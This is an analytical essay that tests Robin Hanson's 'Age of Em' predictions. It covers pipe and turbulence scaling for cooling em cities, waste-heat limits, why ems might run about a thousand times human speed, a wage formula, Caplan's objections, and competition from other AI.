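Hanson claims that pressure and pipe volume both grow logarithmically, whether the flow is smooth or turbulent. He seems to be wrong about turbulent flow, because a pipe system can't keep both pressure and pipe volume to logarithmic growth. Turbulent flow is the kind that matters here, since water moving at one metre per second becomes turbulent in any pipe wider than about two millimetres.

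Engineers can limit the pressure by making the large pipes wider still. If each pipe's width minimises the combined cost of pumping and pipe volume, width grows as the 3/7 power of the flow rate when the flow is turbulent, instead of the 1/3 power when it is smooth. The largest pipes' share of the city and the pressure drop across them then both grow as the 4/7 power of the city's width, so doubling the city's width raises each by about half. Dodds (2009), in *On the optimal form of branching supply and collection networks*, also finds that minimising the volume of a branching network limits how densely the things it supplies can fill a region.

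### At what size does turbulence matter?

Accelerating water to one metre per second takes a pressure of only 0.5% of an atmosphere. Bends and junctions add to the losses. Wechsatol, Lorente and Bejan (2006), in *Tree-shaped flow structures with local junction losses*, find that junctions matter when the square of a network's "svelteness" is below 10. Svelteness is the ratio of the network's outer size to the size of the space inside its pipes. For pipes that fill half a cube, its square is about 1.6, so junctions would matter a great deal. Even if all losses together came to ten times the pressure needed to accelerate the water, the one-kilometre cube would lose only 5% of an atmosphere.

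At the same power density, a ten-kilometre city would need water flowing at ten metres per second. The water would lose five atmospheres of pressure, which ordinary pumps can supply. A hundred-kilometre city would need 100 metres per second and a pressure drop of 500 atmospheres, and pumping would use about 12% as much energy as the computers. So turbulence starts to limit a city between 10 and 100 kilometres across. The water speed needed depends on the city's width multiplied by its power density, so at a megawatt per cubic metre the range would be one to ten kilometres.

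These figures assume that the large pipes get plenty of room. If the largest pipes in the one-kilometre cube had only the 1% of volume that equal shares would give them, split between cold and hot water, the water would have to travel at 50 metres per second. Pumping against turbulence would then take a lot of energy even at one kilometre. The pipes at the bottom also have to withstand almost 100 atmospheres of pressure from the weight of a one-kilometre column of water. The pumps don't have to supply this pressure, because the falling water balances the rising water.

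### Would pipes fill half the city, and would it be worth it?

Hanson gets "roughly half" from the equal split between spending on hardware and spending on energy and cooling. But half the money need not buy half the volume. If a cubic metre of processors costs ten times as much as a cubic metre of pipe, equal spending buys ten times as much pipe as hardware by volume. Spending on power stations and cables reduces the pipes' share, because it leaves less money for them.

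The estimate works best where land is so expensive that rent makes up most of both halves of the budget. A cubic metre then costs about the same whatever it holds, so equal spending buys roughly equal volumes, apart from the money spent on energy. This fits the centre of an em city better than its outskirts. For the city as a whole, half is only a reasonable guess.

Hanson also argues that larger cities can pay for their extra pipes. Economists often model a city's output as its level of activity raised to a power slightly greater than one, so output per cubic metre rises as the city grows. This gain eventually outgrows any cost per cubic metre that rises logarithmically, but not necessarily that of turbulent pipes, which rises as the 4/7 power of the city's width, or about the 0.19 power of its volume. Output would have to grow faster than the 1.19 power of volume to be sure of keeping ahead,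 and Hanson says only that the power is "low". If it is below 1.19, cities would have a most profitable size, though that size could still be very large because pumping costs so little at ten kilometres.

### Where would the heat go?

Cooling a city only moves its heat somewhere else. Lim notes that the heat must end up in a cold sink, usually cold water. Hanson makes the same qualification, concluding that cooling does not limit cities, at least where there are big reservoirs of cool air or water nearby.

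The one-kilometre cube would need 250,000 cubic metres of cooling water a second, comparable to the flow of the Amazon, and all of it would come out near boiling. Diluting that water until it was one degree warmer than its surroundings would take 100 times as much, the flow of a major ocean current. Radiating the heat away instead would take at least 100,000 square kilometres of surface at 100°C, a square more than 300 kilometres wide. The city would therefore have to be on the coast of a deep ocean, or produce much less heat.

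Another reader of Hanson's post argued that the real limit is how fast the Earth can radiate heat into space. One such city would not change the climate much. Its 105 terawatts, spread over the whole planet, come to 0.2 watts per square metre, and the Earth would have to warm by about 0.06°C to radiate the extra heat, before any feedbacks. A hundred such cities would warm it by about 6°C.

Growth could make cooling urgent. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) treats waste heat as a general constraint on any planet whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use exponentially. Energy Central calculates that at the present growth rate, about tenfold a century, in 400 years human energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the surface would reach the boiling point of water. That increase amounts to a little over 13 doublings. Hanson expects the em economy to double every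 few weeks. If energy use kept pace and doubled every three weeks, the same increase would take about 40 weeks, less than the year or two he suggests the whole em era might last.

The reader is therefore right that the planet would become a limit long before the pipes did. But the limit would be on heat, which does not have to grow as fast as computing. In adiabatic hardware, the heat from each processor grows as the square of its speed, so four times as many processors running at half speed give off the same total heat and do twice as much computing. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation, which is wrong for this kind of hardware. If the Earth could take no more heat, ems could keep adding processors and slowing each one down, doubling their computing each time they quadrupled their hardware, until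 leakage cancelled the gain.

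## How do these costs set em speeds and wages?

Over most of the range of em speeds, cost is proportional to speed. An hour of subjective time therefore costs the same at any speed in this range, and hardware costs alone give an employer no reason to prefer fast ems to slow ones. Hanson therefore treats speed as a question of supply and demand. In this range, an em's speed depends on how useful speed is in its job and on what it costs to be near the ems it works with. The range ends at the top cheap speed. Above that, he writes in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and at some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed, no amount of money can buy more speed.

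### What is speed good for?

Some ems control physical things, which have natural rhythms. Human hands and feet swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and human brains react about that fast, because reacting faster would rarely be worth it. Smaller bodies swing faster, so a kilo-em would suit a body about a millimetre tall. An em in charge of a supertanker could run slowly.

In office work, speed matters most for projects that would otherwise take a large part of the economy's doubling time, or that must be finished before a rival's. Speed also helps in negotiations because the faster em can think through more replies, so Hanson expects leaders to run faster than their subordinates. Ems can also speed up to rest. An em who works at human speed but spends 12 subjective hours relaxing and sleeping at 1,000 times human speed is back at work in 43 seconds.

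Avoiding coordination is another reason to run ems faster. An employer can give two related tasks to two ems who talk to each other, or to one em running twice as fast. The single em doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, but it probably has less suitable skills for one of the tasks and loses time switching between them. Hanson thinks the single faster em is often the better choice in design and management. One very fast em might write a whole software system, or fill the top thousand management jobs in a large firm.

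However, ems can converse more easily when their speeds match. Ems who often talk to humans would run near human speed, and others would settle on a few common speeds. Hanson expects each common speed to be about eight times the next slowest. An em can still meet a faster colleague by moving temporarily to faster hardware.

### Why about a thousand times human speed?

Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if a signal's round trip takes less time than the ems take to react. If a person reacts in 0.1 seconds, a kilo-em reacts in 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the ems can be at most 15 kilometres apart. In glass fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is about 10 kilometres.

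Careers give ems a reason to run faster. Hanson argues in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that minds become less adaptable with experience, which limits a useful career to perhaps several centuries. To finish its career before the economy changes too much, an em has to fit it into about one doubling time. The table shows both effects, using the book's doubling time of one month.

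| Speed (human = 1) | Farthest comfortable conversation | Subjective time in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1 month |
| 250 | 60 km | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 83 years |
| 4,000 | 3.75 km | 333 years |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 83,000 years |

The publisher's abstract of the chapter *Variations* says Hanson estimates that ems typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, within a factor of four. At 250 times human speed, an em's job would change several times in a century-long career. At 4,000 times, an em could complete a three-century career in a month, but could talk comfortably only across a fairly small city.

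The estimate depends heavily on how long the economy takes to double. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and at that rate an em running at seven times human speed could fit a century-long career into one doubling. This argument would then no longer support a speed of a thousand times human, though the other reasons for speed would remain.

Signal delays also explain why ems would pay for central space. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, asks on Econlib why virtual beings would need to live near one another. Ems running at human speed mostly wouldn't, since they could talk without noticeable delay across 15,000 kilometres, which covers most of the Earth. A kilo-em 100 kilometres from its colleagues would notice a lag in every exchange. Faster ems gain more from having many others nearby, so Hanson expects them to outbid slower ones for city centres. But he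 often places the very fastest ems at the edges, perhaps because they have so few others within range that a central location is of little use to them.

### Why wouldn't everyone run at top speed?

A critic asked Hanson online why anyone doing office work would run slowly if a subjective hour costs no more at high speed. Hanson replied that faster ems have to be closer together to talk naturally, which means more expensive space. The critic doubted that this mattered, since even a fast em in a cheap location should have millions or billions of others within range. Hanson answered that a task requires talking to particular people, and that most tasks need to be done at a certain time, with little reward for finishing much sooner.

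The critic's guess about numbers is too optimistic at the highest speeds. At the power density of the earlier one-kilometre city, a sphere 15 metres in radius could lose about 1.5 gigawatts of heat. If a human-speed em uses 20 watts, a mega-em uses 20 megawatts, and the sphere could cool about 70 of them. If a human-speed em uses 5,000 watts, the sphere couldn't cool even one mega-em. The one-kilometre city could cool at least 20 million kilo-ems, all within easy reach of each other.

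The critic also asked why Hanson's example firm, with 256 workers and 64 line managers at human speed and a chief executive at 21 times human speed, couldn't instead have 16 workers, four line managers and a chief executive, all at 16 times human speed. They would do the same work with about a sixteenth of the memory. Unless the base speed is far higher than Hanson thinks, this saves little, because memory is a tiny part of an em's cost at human speed. But a firm of 21 should be easier to coordinate than a firm of 321, and Hanson himself counts coordination as a reason to run ems faster. The larger firm makes sense mainly if its jobs need many different skills or have to keep pace with slow events outside.

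Hanson has also argued the critic's side, in the Overcoming Bias post *Em City By Combo Auction*. It describes city-centre ems running as fast as possible until doubling their speed would much more than double their computing costs. The later estimate of about a thousand therefore depends on judgements about how much ems gain from talking across a city, which are much less certain than the speed of light.

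Hanson expects typical speeds to decline slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them, but the decline might be faster. If a one-kilometre city grew in every direction at constant density and doubled in volume every month, it would be 16 kilometres wide after a year, about the limit for kilo-ems to talk comfortably across it. After two years it would be 256 kilometres wide, and ems could do so only at speeds up to about 60 times human speed. Waste heat would stop such growth long before then. For speeds to fall only slowly, hardware would have to become much denser and cooler, or ems would have to give up talking across the whole city.

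### What would an em earn?

Hanson gives Gizmodo a rule for wages with three parts. When factories can make em computers quickly, the wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Per subjective hour of work, this is

w = h + T/(N·L) + e

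where *h* is the hourly cost of hardware with its energy, cooling and space, *T* is the cost of training one em, *N* is the number of copies, *L* is the number of hours each copy works, and *e* is the extra pay that attracts a competitor.

Suppose, as an invented example, that hardware costs $1 per subjective hour and training one em costs $100,000. If a thousand copies of it each work 10,000 hours, training adds one cent an hour, for a total of $1.01. A wage 49 cents above that is enough to attract a competitor.

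| | Per subjective hour, either em | Per objective hour, human-speed em | Per objective hour, kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and utilities | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| Training | $0.01 | $0.01 | $10 |
| Extra pay | $0.49 | $0.49 | $490 |
| Wage | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1,500 |

The kilo-em earns a thousand times as much per clock hour, but in that hour it does a thousand hours of work and has a thousand hours of life to pay for. Its standard of living is the same, except that it may pay higher rent to be near other fast ems. If only one em had taken the training, the employer would have to pay $10 an hour to cover its cost, bringing the wage to $11.49.

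Copying removes other differences in pay. Today a good lawyer earns more than a good janitor partly because good lawyers are scarce. In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson explains that the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Wages would still vary with the cost of training.

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. The number of people matters because copies of one person could agree to hold out for higher wages. If only one scanned person were any good at surgery, that person's copies could charge almost as much as human surgeons. With a thousand people, there are probably several good candidates for each job, and only two need to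 be willing to undercut each other for wages to fall.

The ems must also be free to make as many copies as there are jobs. A worldwide limit on copying could keep wages high, but Hanson thinks enforcing it would take strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He expects minimum wages to have a similar problem. The further they rise above the market wage, the more employers gain by using hidden copies, and the more business strict cities lose to lax ones.

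A reader on Overcoming Bias objects that even a wage of about twice the hardware cost is too high, because some ems would accept almost any life over none and would outbid the rest until wages equalled hardware costs, making *e* zero in the formula. But an em who works 12 hours of each subjective day also needs hardware for the other 12, so it must earn twice the hardware cost for every hour it works. Employers can avoid this with "spurs", copies that start rested, work for a few hours and then end or retire. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, so on his own assumptions the reader is probably right that wages would be closer to the hardware cost than to twice it.

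### What happens as computing gets cheaper?

Since hardware is the main cost of em labour, em wages fall as computing gets cheaper. If an em's wage and hardware bill both halve, it can still afford the same amount of subjective time. It loses buying power only for things that haven't fallen in price, such as land or physical travel.

The population then grows faster than the economy. *Variations* measures population by weighting each em by its speed, so a kilo-em counts as a thousand human-speed ems. Suppose the economy doubles while the price of processors falls to a quarter. With reversible hardware, the cost of computing falls by half if energy and cooling costs don't change. If spending on ems also doubles, it supports four times the speed-weighted population.

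A reader of Caplan's asked what the ems would produce. Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

Retirement becomes very cheap because a retired em can slow down. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of an em that has $10 in savings and would need $100 a year to run at human speed. At a thousandth of human speed it needs ten cents a year, which the savings provide at 1% interest. The example leaves out the cost of storing the mind, but this is small at that speed if the base speed is at most a ten-thousandth of human speed. The interest rate is also very low for an economy that doubles every month. If the savings grew as fast as the economy, they would pay for most of the cost of running at human speed.

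An em who retires at one thousandth of human speed may not survive long enough to enjoy retirement. If the em era lasts two years, the retiree experiences less than 18 hours of it. Wars, revolutions or whatever follows the em era could arrive before a full day has passed for the retiree.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan accepts the central argument about wages. He thinks the Malthusian model, in which population grows until wages fall to subsistence, has failed for humans over recent centuries but would apply to minds that can be copied like software. He disagrees about who would receive the wage. In Econlib (2016), he argues that humans would choose docile people to copy and keep the copies as slaves. Owners usually can't tell how much a slave can produce, but the owner of an em could run a few dozen copies under extreme threats, see what they achieved, and demand the same from all the others.

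Hanson replies that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. In the formula, an owner still pays for hardware and training, so saves at most *e*, or 49 cents an hour in the example. Hanson adds in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that nobody motivates today's most productive people this way. Caplan answers in Econlib (2016) that the research covers workers who are free to quit, and points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly in fear of death.

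One successful weapons programme is weak evidence about most jobs, but Caplan is right that studies of free workers don't settle the matter. Whether ems are enslaved or free makes little difference to the cost of labour, because both need the same hardware, but it makes a large difference to retirement. If, as Caplan expects, humans own the ems and the ems own nothing, the ems would have no savings to retire on, however cheap retirement was.

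His objection to Hanson's growth estimate matters more for speeds. Hanson bases the one-month doubling time partly on past jumps in growth and partly on how fast machines can make more machines. The book's example is a 3D printer that can print half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in five weeks. Hanson expects growth to speed up mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, so a shortage of labour would no longer hold the economy back. He does not think faster minds would add much to growth.

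Caplan expects zoning, regulation and shortages of key resources to hold growth back. He puts the chance that ems would lead to the economy doubling every month at one in a million at most, and would be amazed if they even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson points out that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Caplan answers that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks.

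One in a million is far too confident, given that growth has jumped by a large factor twice before. But the printer is poor evidence of how fast a whole economy can grow, because an economy also has to double its mines, power stations and chip factories. Slower growth would not keep wages up, because if factories couldn't make enough computers, the rental price of computers would rise and their owners would collect the difference. Slower growth would, however, weaken the career argument for running a thousand times faster than a human.

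### What if other AI arrives first?

Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. He bases this on asking AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their subfields had come toward human ability in that time. In a talk on the book, he says they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

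AI has progressed much faster. Clark lists an AI system passing the bar exam in March 2023, silver-medal and then gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025, and AI co-authoring new proofs in 2025. By late 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Brain emulation has not got beyond wiring maps of small animals. Hanson was still presenting the em scenario in 2026, but its premise that ems will arrive before AI can do human work is already wrong for much of the office work he expects ems to do.

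A cheaper substitute for ems would not change the wage rule, but the rule would apply to fewer jobs. The rule gives the lowest wage at which an em can pay for its hardware and keep running. If that wage is $1.50 an hour and another kind of AI does the same work for 10 cents, ems can't accept less to compete, so employers wouldn't hire them for that job.

Ems might still do the jobs that other AI did badly. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson describes how machines at first raise human wages by making the remaining human jobs more valuable, and can later lower them by taking over those jobs too. Em wages would not get this initial rise, at least once many people had been scanned. Employers would respond to more valuable em jobs by making more copies, which would keep the wage close to the cost of hardware.

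Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias that such jobs might last because emulation would end an advantage other software has over human minds. Other software runs on computers that get better every year, while human minds are stuck on biological hardware that hardly improves. Brain software could run on the same computers, but it would have to simulate a brain, which takes an enormous amount of computing. On the rough estimate given earlier, one human-speed em would cost about $80,000 an hour on present supercomputers. Another AI that did the same work for $40 an hour would be 2,000 times cheaper.
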